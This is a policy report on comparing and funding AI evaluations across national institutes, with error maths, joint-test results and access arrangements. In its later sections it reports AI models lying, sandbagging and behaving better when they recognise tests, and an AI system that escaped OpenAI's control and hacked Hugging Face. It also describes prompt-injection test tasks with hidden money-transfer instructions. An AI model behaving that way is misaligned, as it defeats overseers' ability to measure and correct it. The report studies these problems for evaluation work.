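E = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(U₁² + U₂²),

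where U₁ and U₂ are the 95% uncertainties of the two values. A score beyond ±1 means that the stated uncertainties probably don't explain the difference.

AI models have no reference value, but two institutes can use the same formula to compare their results with each other. Suppose one reports that a model solves 62% ± 5 of a set of tasks, and the other reports 74% ± 6:

E = (62 − 74) / √(5² + 6²) = −12 / 7.8 ≈ −1.5.

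They disagree, so at least one of them has overlooked a source of error, or they have measured different things.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, and they aren't if both institutes used the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises both results, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the errors, the denominator should be √(U₁² + U₂² − 2rU₁U₂). For two closer results, 66% ± 5 and 72% ± 6, the simple formula gives a score of about 0.8 in size, which counts as agreement. With a correlation of 0.8, the denominator falls from 7.8 to 3.6 and the score rises to 1.7, which counts as disagreement. The simple formula is therefore too lenient for AI tests with shared tasks.

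### Three institutes test one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024, just before its founding meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores they measured on two public benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The F1 score used for SQuAD 2.0 combines precision and recall.

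| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes didn't define the ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard errors. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and a score of 96.4% on that many has a standard error of 0.5 points. The 95% uncertainties are therefore about twice as large. For the British and American results on GSM8K, this gives

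E = (94.8 − 96.4) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ −1.0,

which is right at the limit. Both institutes used the same questions, so they probably did disagree slightly, even after the teams had debugged their code together. On SQuAD 2.0 the score is about −9.4.

On GSM8K, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one. The three teams shared code and logs and traced the gaps to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how long the model could reason. On SQuAD 2.0, the gaps came from the prompts, which the teams had varied on purpose. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave only basic instructions.

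Neither team made a mistake in producing the gap of more than nine points on SQuAD 2.0. Their stated uncertainties covered the sample of questions but not the choice of prompt, which mattered far more. If both teams had widened their uncertainties to ±10 points to account for the prompt, the score for the comparison would have been about 0.7 and their results would have agreed, but neither result would have been much use for comparing models. Institutes can avoid this by agreeing on a prompt beforehand, or by each trying many prompts and reporting the range.

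This was the closest the network has come to a real interlaboratory comparison, since three teams measured the same object separately. But Singapore reported no uncertainty, and it corrected its GSM8K result after seeing the other teams' results, which the rules of a key comparison are designed to prevent. Comparing and then correcting results was a good way to find bugs, but it makes the final agreement weak evidence that the teams would agree next time. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance, which would help.

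### Later exercises shared out the work

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages. Because only one laboratory took measurements, the exercise couldn't show whether different laboratories would get the same results.

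The same nine members took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. The United States, the network's tenth member, was not listed for either exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking.

For the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. Singapore again ran the main tests. People who knew each language then judged whether the agent had behaved safely, and two other models judged the same records.

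| Measurement | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour, larger closed model | 46% | 33–57% |
| Safe behaviour, smaller open-weight model | 23% | 14–35% |
| Disagreement with people, larger closed judge | 23% | 15–36% |
| Disagreement with people, smaller open-weight judge | 28% | 23–41% |

The safety figures look alarming partly because they count some incompetence as a safety failure. On some of the innocent tasks, an agent failed the safety test if it couldn't work the tools, and such failures were common. The sample was also small, at 156 tasks and a single run, so a rate of 40% has a sampling interval of about ±8 points.

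The judging results are more useful to other evaluators, many of whom rely on models to score long transcripts. When one agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, the judge models classified the task as harmless. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Institutes in two countries could therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether the agent is safe.

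A key comparison fails if someone drops the steel weight between laboratories, and translation caused a similar problem here. A translator sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool. The agent then faced a different test from the English one, so some differences in results between languages came from the translation, not the agent.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 40 hard exercises and 79 easier ones. The teams started with the same settings, then each varied different ones. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even though one model had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the hard exercises. That model was evidently using up its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

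According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. In the full report, Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random and that Model F was unaffected, but the summary swaps the two models. Anyone choosing settings for either model would have to check the data.

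By dividing the work, the members tested more settings than any one of them could have tested alone. But comparing laboratories requires them to repeat the same work, which the members mostly avoided in the later exercises. The main exception was a check in which Australia, Japan and Korea reviewed Singapore's judgements of the English records. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 likewise produced one joint assessment, so outsiders did not have two results to compare.

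### What the network agreed in 2026

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK Government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become the network's coordinator.

The network published a statement of practices in February 2026, reprinted in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on eight points:

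- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday performance.
- Check quality, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Give uncertainty estimates and make test conditions realistic.
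- Consider different languages and cultures.

These are sensible, but none would settle a dispute between two institutes. The statement calls for uncertainty estimates but doesn't list the sources of error they must include, and it has no counterpart to the E score. The members also left five questions open, including how much evaluators should disclose. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute later argued for disclosing as much as possible, except dangerous test data and working jailbreaks. That exception covers much of what another laboratory would need to repeat a test for weapons or hacking risks.

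The network (NAAIMES) goes further on comparability in *Best Practice*, its guidance of July 2026. It advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but allows them to use different prompts for different models when they want to find out what each can do. This is fairer to the models, but two institutes can both follow the guidance and get results as far apart as those on SQuAD 2.0 unless they document and compare their prompts. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

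### AI at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures

The BIPM has the comparison procedures that the AI network lacks, but so far it has made little use of them for AI. Its 2024 workshop for institute directors included talks on AI by France's LNE and Germany's PTB, according to the BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*. The LNE speaker, Agnès Delaborde, discussed bias, uncertainty and certification in generative AI. She also contributed to the network's test of agents, so the two groups overlap at least somewhat.

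The bureau's forum on digitalisation now has a task group on AI. BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI* lists NPL as the chair, with members from Thailand, Singapore, Sweden, Mexico, Switzerland, the United States, Brazil and China. NIST and NIM are both members, so the group is one of the few places where American and Chinese government measurement specialists can discuss AI as colleagues. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have organised a comparison of AI evaluations.

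National institutes could compare their AI measurements fairly easily by all testing the same open-weight model. Such a model is in some ways better for this than a steel weight sent from one laboratory to the next, because every laboratory can have an identical copy and confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. The coordinating institute could send out the model with a set of new tasks, and each institute would return a score and an itemised uncertainty before seeing any other result. The coordinator would have to fix the scoring rules and either fix the prompt or ask for the range of scores across many prompts.

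The institutes could make such a comparison without any developer's permission, though it wouldn't show whether the tasks predict anything useful. It also wouldn't help with closed models, which a developer can change between one laboratory's test and the next.

### China's plan for AI metrology

Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported on 28 May 2026 that China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which is NIM's parent body, and the country's economic planning agency had issued a guideline on AI metrology. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* by 戴 (2026), lists the six areas it covers: basic support, general technologies, core technologies, technical specifications for metrology, metrology services, and the use of AI in metrology.

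*给人工智能装上“仪表盘”* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper 经济日报, says the guideline is meant to solve three problems: measurements of AI are inaccurate, can't be compared and are hard to trace. The remedies include national centres to develop measurement technology, new equipment based on Chinese intellectual property, and methods for monitoring the internal states of AI systems. The last is ambitious, since LNE tests systems from the outside and there is not yet an agreed quantity for what goes on inside a neural network.

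The proposals on data are closer to ordinary metrology. The guideline calls for datasets of the highest metrological quality, standard reference datasets and test datasets. This looks like the chain that links the kilogram to a shop's scales, with the best data at the top and everyday test data checked against it. For software that finds tumours, the top dataset might contain scans with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. It is much less clear what the top dataset would contain for a chatbot that gives legal advice.

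According to *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026), the plan would share data across industries so that developers can both train and evaluate AI with it. But the institutes will also need to keep test data from developers, as NIST does with its photographs of faces.

The guideline applies to 14 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport. SAMR plans to build several research centres and start with pilots in healthcare and in its own market supervision. Neither Xinhua's Chinese report nor Tang's account mentions a budget, a deadline or a number of centres, so it is hard to judge whether the programme is on schedule. Neither describes any tests for hacking or weapons risks. The plan is mainly about the quality of industrial products, so it is closer to LNE's work than to that of the British and American institutes.

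The first results are groundwork. By mid-June SAMR had approved a national committee on standard reference data, whose fields include AI. *全国标准参考数据计量技术委员会获批成立* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, compares such data to standard weights and acknowledges that China is far behind developed countries. In November SAMR approved the country's first unified method for testing the performance of computing clusters that train and run large models, according to 第一财经's *《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》指导性技术文件发布* (2026). The method came through China's standards system and may not be a product of the guideline. Cluster performance is also easier to measure than reasoning, because laboratories already know how to measure time and electricity.

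### Are two measurement systems forming?

China and the AI network already have largely separate systems for testing dangerous capabilities. China is not one of the network's ten members, and the American centre has described its participation as partly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists among its aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to give each other their best hacking tests, because these could reveal what their own specialists know how to attack.

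The question is still open for industrial AI. China wants reference data and equipment that it controls, and the report on the new committee presents this as a matter of self-reliance. China could have both and still compare its measurements with other countries', as countries that build their own mass standards do. The 1999 arrangement works because many institutes can make the measurement independently. China also takes part in the international committees on AI standards, and 经济日报's *市场监管总局：大力推进“人工智能+”行业应用标准国际化布局* (2026) reported that in November 2026 SAMR was promoting its industrial AI standards abroad.

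A split over reference datasets would do the most practical harm. Suppose a program finds 94% of tumours on China's reference scans and 86% on Europe's, because the patients and scanners differ. Both results could be correct, but if regulators in both places required 90%, the program would be approved in China and rejected in Europe. The exporter would have to test everything twice, which is the problem the 1999 arrangement was meant to solve for physical measurements. NIM and its European counterparts could reduce the problem by running the same few programs on both datasets and publishing the differences in results. They could do this through the BIPM without China joining the AI network. If each institute ran the programs on its own computers, neither side would have to hand over its data.

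## What limits public agencies in testing frontier models

Institutes that want to compare their AI measurements need access to frontier models and staff who can get the models to perform at their best. Public agencies are short of both. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let private evaluators work inside the companies, on terms well beyond what governments have publicly obtained.

### Money, staff and pay

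The US center had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, according to the think tank IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute gets £66 million (about $89 million) a year. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. That is nearly twice its current annual budget.

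The metrology institutes work on a smaller scale. NPL's Centre for AI Measurement has about £2.6 million a year, one twenty-fifth of the AI Security Institute's budget. In 2021, LNE had about fifteen engineers and PhDs specialising in AI.

IFP estimates that the American center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, or $26 million for a basic version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP's model assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, which comes to about $350,000 with benefits and other costs. It then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors and 8% for computing:

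$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per person.

At that rate $15 million pays for about 33 people. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff alone.

AI companies pay far more than public agencies. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs at roughly $315,000 to $560,000 a year plus shares, while Britain's AI Security Institute offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. Some excellent people accept the lower pay. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But an agency also needs dozens of good engineers who stay for years, and some people have already left CAISI.

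Special hiring powers would help only if they came with money. H.R. 9363 would let the center hire 15 specialists outside the normal pay rules. Paying each of them $560,000 instead of $195,200 would add $5.5 million a year to salary costs, more than half of the center's appropriation.

### What one agent evaluation costs

Developers rarely publish what an evaluation costs, but token limits and list prices allow a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input the model had recently read. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens can qualify for the discount.

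One attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated company network in the Kimi K3 assessment, can use 100 million tokens. If 95 million of these are discounted input, 4 million are new input and 1 million are output, the attempt costs

95 × $0.50 + 4 × $5 + 1 × $25 ≈ $93.

Without the discount it would cost $520. A broader test might run the 119 hacking tasks from the international network's third exercise ten times in each of five setups, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt. That comes to almost 30 billion tokens, or about $28,000 with the discount and $155,000 without it.

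Longer tasks raise the cost faster than their length suggests. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far. A task of 100 steps then uses

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5 million tokens,

and a task of 200 steps uses about 20 million. Twice the length means four times the tokens, unless the agent saves some by summarising its earlier work. Halving the sampling error also takes four times as many runs. An evaluator who does both pays 16 times as much, between about $440,000 and $2.5 million. IFP's formula would leave the American center roughly $1 million a year for all its computing.

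Testing also takes a lot of staff time. The five setups would produce 5,950 transcripts, and one person would need more than seven weeks to read one in twenty of them at an hour each. A baseline from ten human experts on The Last Ones would take about 200 hours of skilled work.

Shared public computing is one proposed remedy. The US National Science Foundation is setting up a center to widen researchers' access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). This could help universities and metrology institutes test open-weight models, which they can run themselves, but not closed models, which run on their developers' computers. OpenAI is paying the computing costs of one of its new outside evaluators, which is generous but gives the company some control over how much testing is done.

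### Inside the company and outside it

The US center's agreements give it early access to models and let it share results with the developer in confidence and attack safeguards without breaking the terms of service, according to slides by NIST (2026). Britain's institute has similar relationships with developers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release.

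Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI lost control of an AI system that then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The problem arose long before the final version existed, so a test of that version couldn't have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the developer's own monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

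Anthropic was the first of the two companies to open up to outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was getting "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

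In November OpenAI followed with agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | US center | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 30 days before wider release under the June order, and after release | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | New models, some with outer filters off | Employee-like access | Selected public and unreleased models, and versions from training | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
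| Training information | None mentioned in NIST's summary of its agreements | Employee-like access | Training data, results and monitoring records | Transcripts from training and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | White House reportedly paused reports in June 2026 | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Same, and nothing on internal-only models |

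The first published result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a redaction can remove. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached METR's conclusions. METR had the right to disclose these facts about the redactions, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

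OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce accepts no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) also provides for disclosure periods, which can delay a report.

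Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

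Even with these restrictions, private evaluators can examine things that testing a finished model can't reveal. They can also say when a company has withheld something, a right that any public agency should want in its own agreements. The American center would find it difficult to copy the arrangement, because six people at each of the five developers with testing agreements would take up 30 of the roughly 33 posts it can afford.

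With a legal right of access, a public agency would not need a company's invitation to test its model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Act provides for this when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or when the Commission is investigating serious risks, so the power is closer to an inspection after a warning than to a routine test before release. Agencies with a right of access would also still need people who know what to look for in a training run.

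### Three years for a comparison, two months for a model

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| EU quality management standard, from first request to adoption | Three years and two months |
| Comparison of kilogram standards | Three-year cycle |
| NIST's first test kit for detecting deepfakes, from working group to planned release | About eight months |
| Open-weight models catching up with closed ones at hacking | Four to seven months |
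| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | About two months |
| Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | One week |

The figure for hacking comes from the British AI Security Institute, which had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So if a closed model gains a dangerous skill, a government has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model about as capable. A standard that takes three years can't help with that model, though it may help test its successors.

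Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When researchers released ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, in March 2025, the best models solved fewer than 5% of them. About 13 months later, GPT-5.5 solved 79% in CAISI's tests. IFP nevertheless expects that the center's tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", and that staff could then move to other work. That may be true of the software that runs a test, but it is very optimistic about the tasks themselves. An agency that followed IFP's plan could find that its test writers had moved to other work just as it needed new questions.

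The Kimi K3 assessment shows that public agencies can work fast when the tests already exist. Standards bodies could therefore focus on what changes slowly, such as how to record test settings or state uncertainty, and leave the tasks to the testers. Each new set of tasks would need to overlap with the old one, as a reworded survey question does.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a steel weight on a laboratory balance. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

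Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI on this. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

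Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of tests that it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

With 1,000 trials, the 95% sampling interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.8%, well below the true 10%. More trials would narrow the interval around the wrong figure. An interlaboratory comparison wouldn't expose the error either, because a second laboratory using the same tests would agree with the first.

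The problem is milder in tests of dangerous skills. A success still proves that the model can do the task, but a failure might mean that it didn't try, so evaluators would have a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit.

Most of the partial solutions require deeper access. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning, which sometimes includes statements that the model may be in a test. Apollo will look for sabotage in records of OpenAI's internal use of its models, rather than in tests. Public agencies depend on what developers show them of closed models, but they can inspect an open-weight model's internal states or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability appears.

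### Accrediting private testers

If governments can't do all the testing themselves, they could check outside testers through accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. NIST already accredits laboratories through a programme called NVLAP, as do UKAS in Britain and COFRAC in France through their own programmes.

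But an accredited laboratory's results are only as good as the method it follows. The NVLAP-accredited laboratories that test cryptographic products for NIST had no reason to fail products containing Dual_EC_DRBG, because the generator was in the standard. LNE found that AI testers don't yet have an agreed standard to follow.

An accreditation body could test skill more directly by sending every laboratory an open-weight model secretly trained to hide an ability and seeing which laboratories found the ability.

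Accreditation also doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. It favors private auditors under government oversight, predicting that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence of federal agencies. Neutral assignment would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the client, but the fee scheme would be voluntary, so a developer expecting a bad result could stay out.

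### Leaving the frontier to security agencies

The National Security Agency has skilled hackers, secure computers and much more money than NIST's center, so it is a sensible choice for testing whether a model can break into networks. But the agency's new benchmark covers only hacking. NIST's center already leads a taskforce on other national security risks that includes the NSA, the energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists in biology or nuclear weapons can contribute through the taskforce without taking over all the testing.

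In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. She proposes that research centers with long-term federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers have secure buildings and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money.

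They would still depend on the Pentagon, which also buys AI and was in an open dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Her proposal would provide the missing second opinion, but a developer on bad terms with the Pentagon could reasonably ask for an assessor with a different sponsor.

### Whether companies act on the findings

Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American center. The difference in money and staff could explain this, although the center shares its results in confidence and companies do not have to mention them.

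The fullest count of how often companies publicly act on outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. They identified 211 findings of a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, 179 of which met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no public record of the company both responding with a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, and crediting the finding.

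The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. Public agencies may do better than the count suggests, because much of their work reaches companies privately before release. But outsiders can't verify that, and voters who pay for the tests have little besides the count to go on. The study found some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one led to binding action.

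Good measurements may also have no effect on a decision politicians are already making. The American center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to take it offline in June 2026, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

The AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks and can't block a release, but some people expect tests to prevent harms that the testers weren't looking for. In Parliament, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The outcome reflects the institute's remit and powers more than the quality of its tests.

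Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those for food, drugs and transport. A duty to reply would be the least burdensome of these. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. However, the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it makes to the department, and give reasons for refusing one. A similar rule for AI developers would need a shorter deadline, since 90 days is longer than the time between the releases of Z.ai's last two models.
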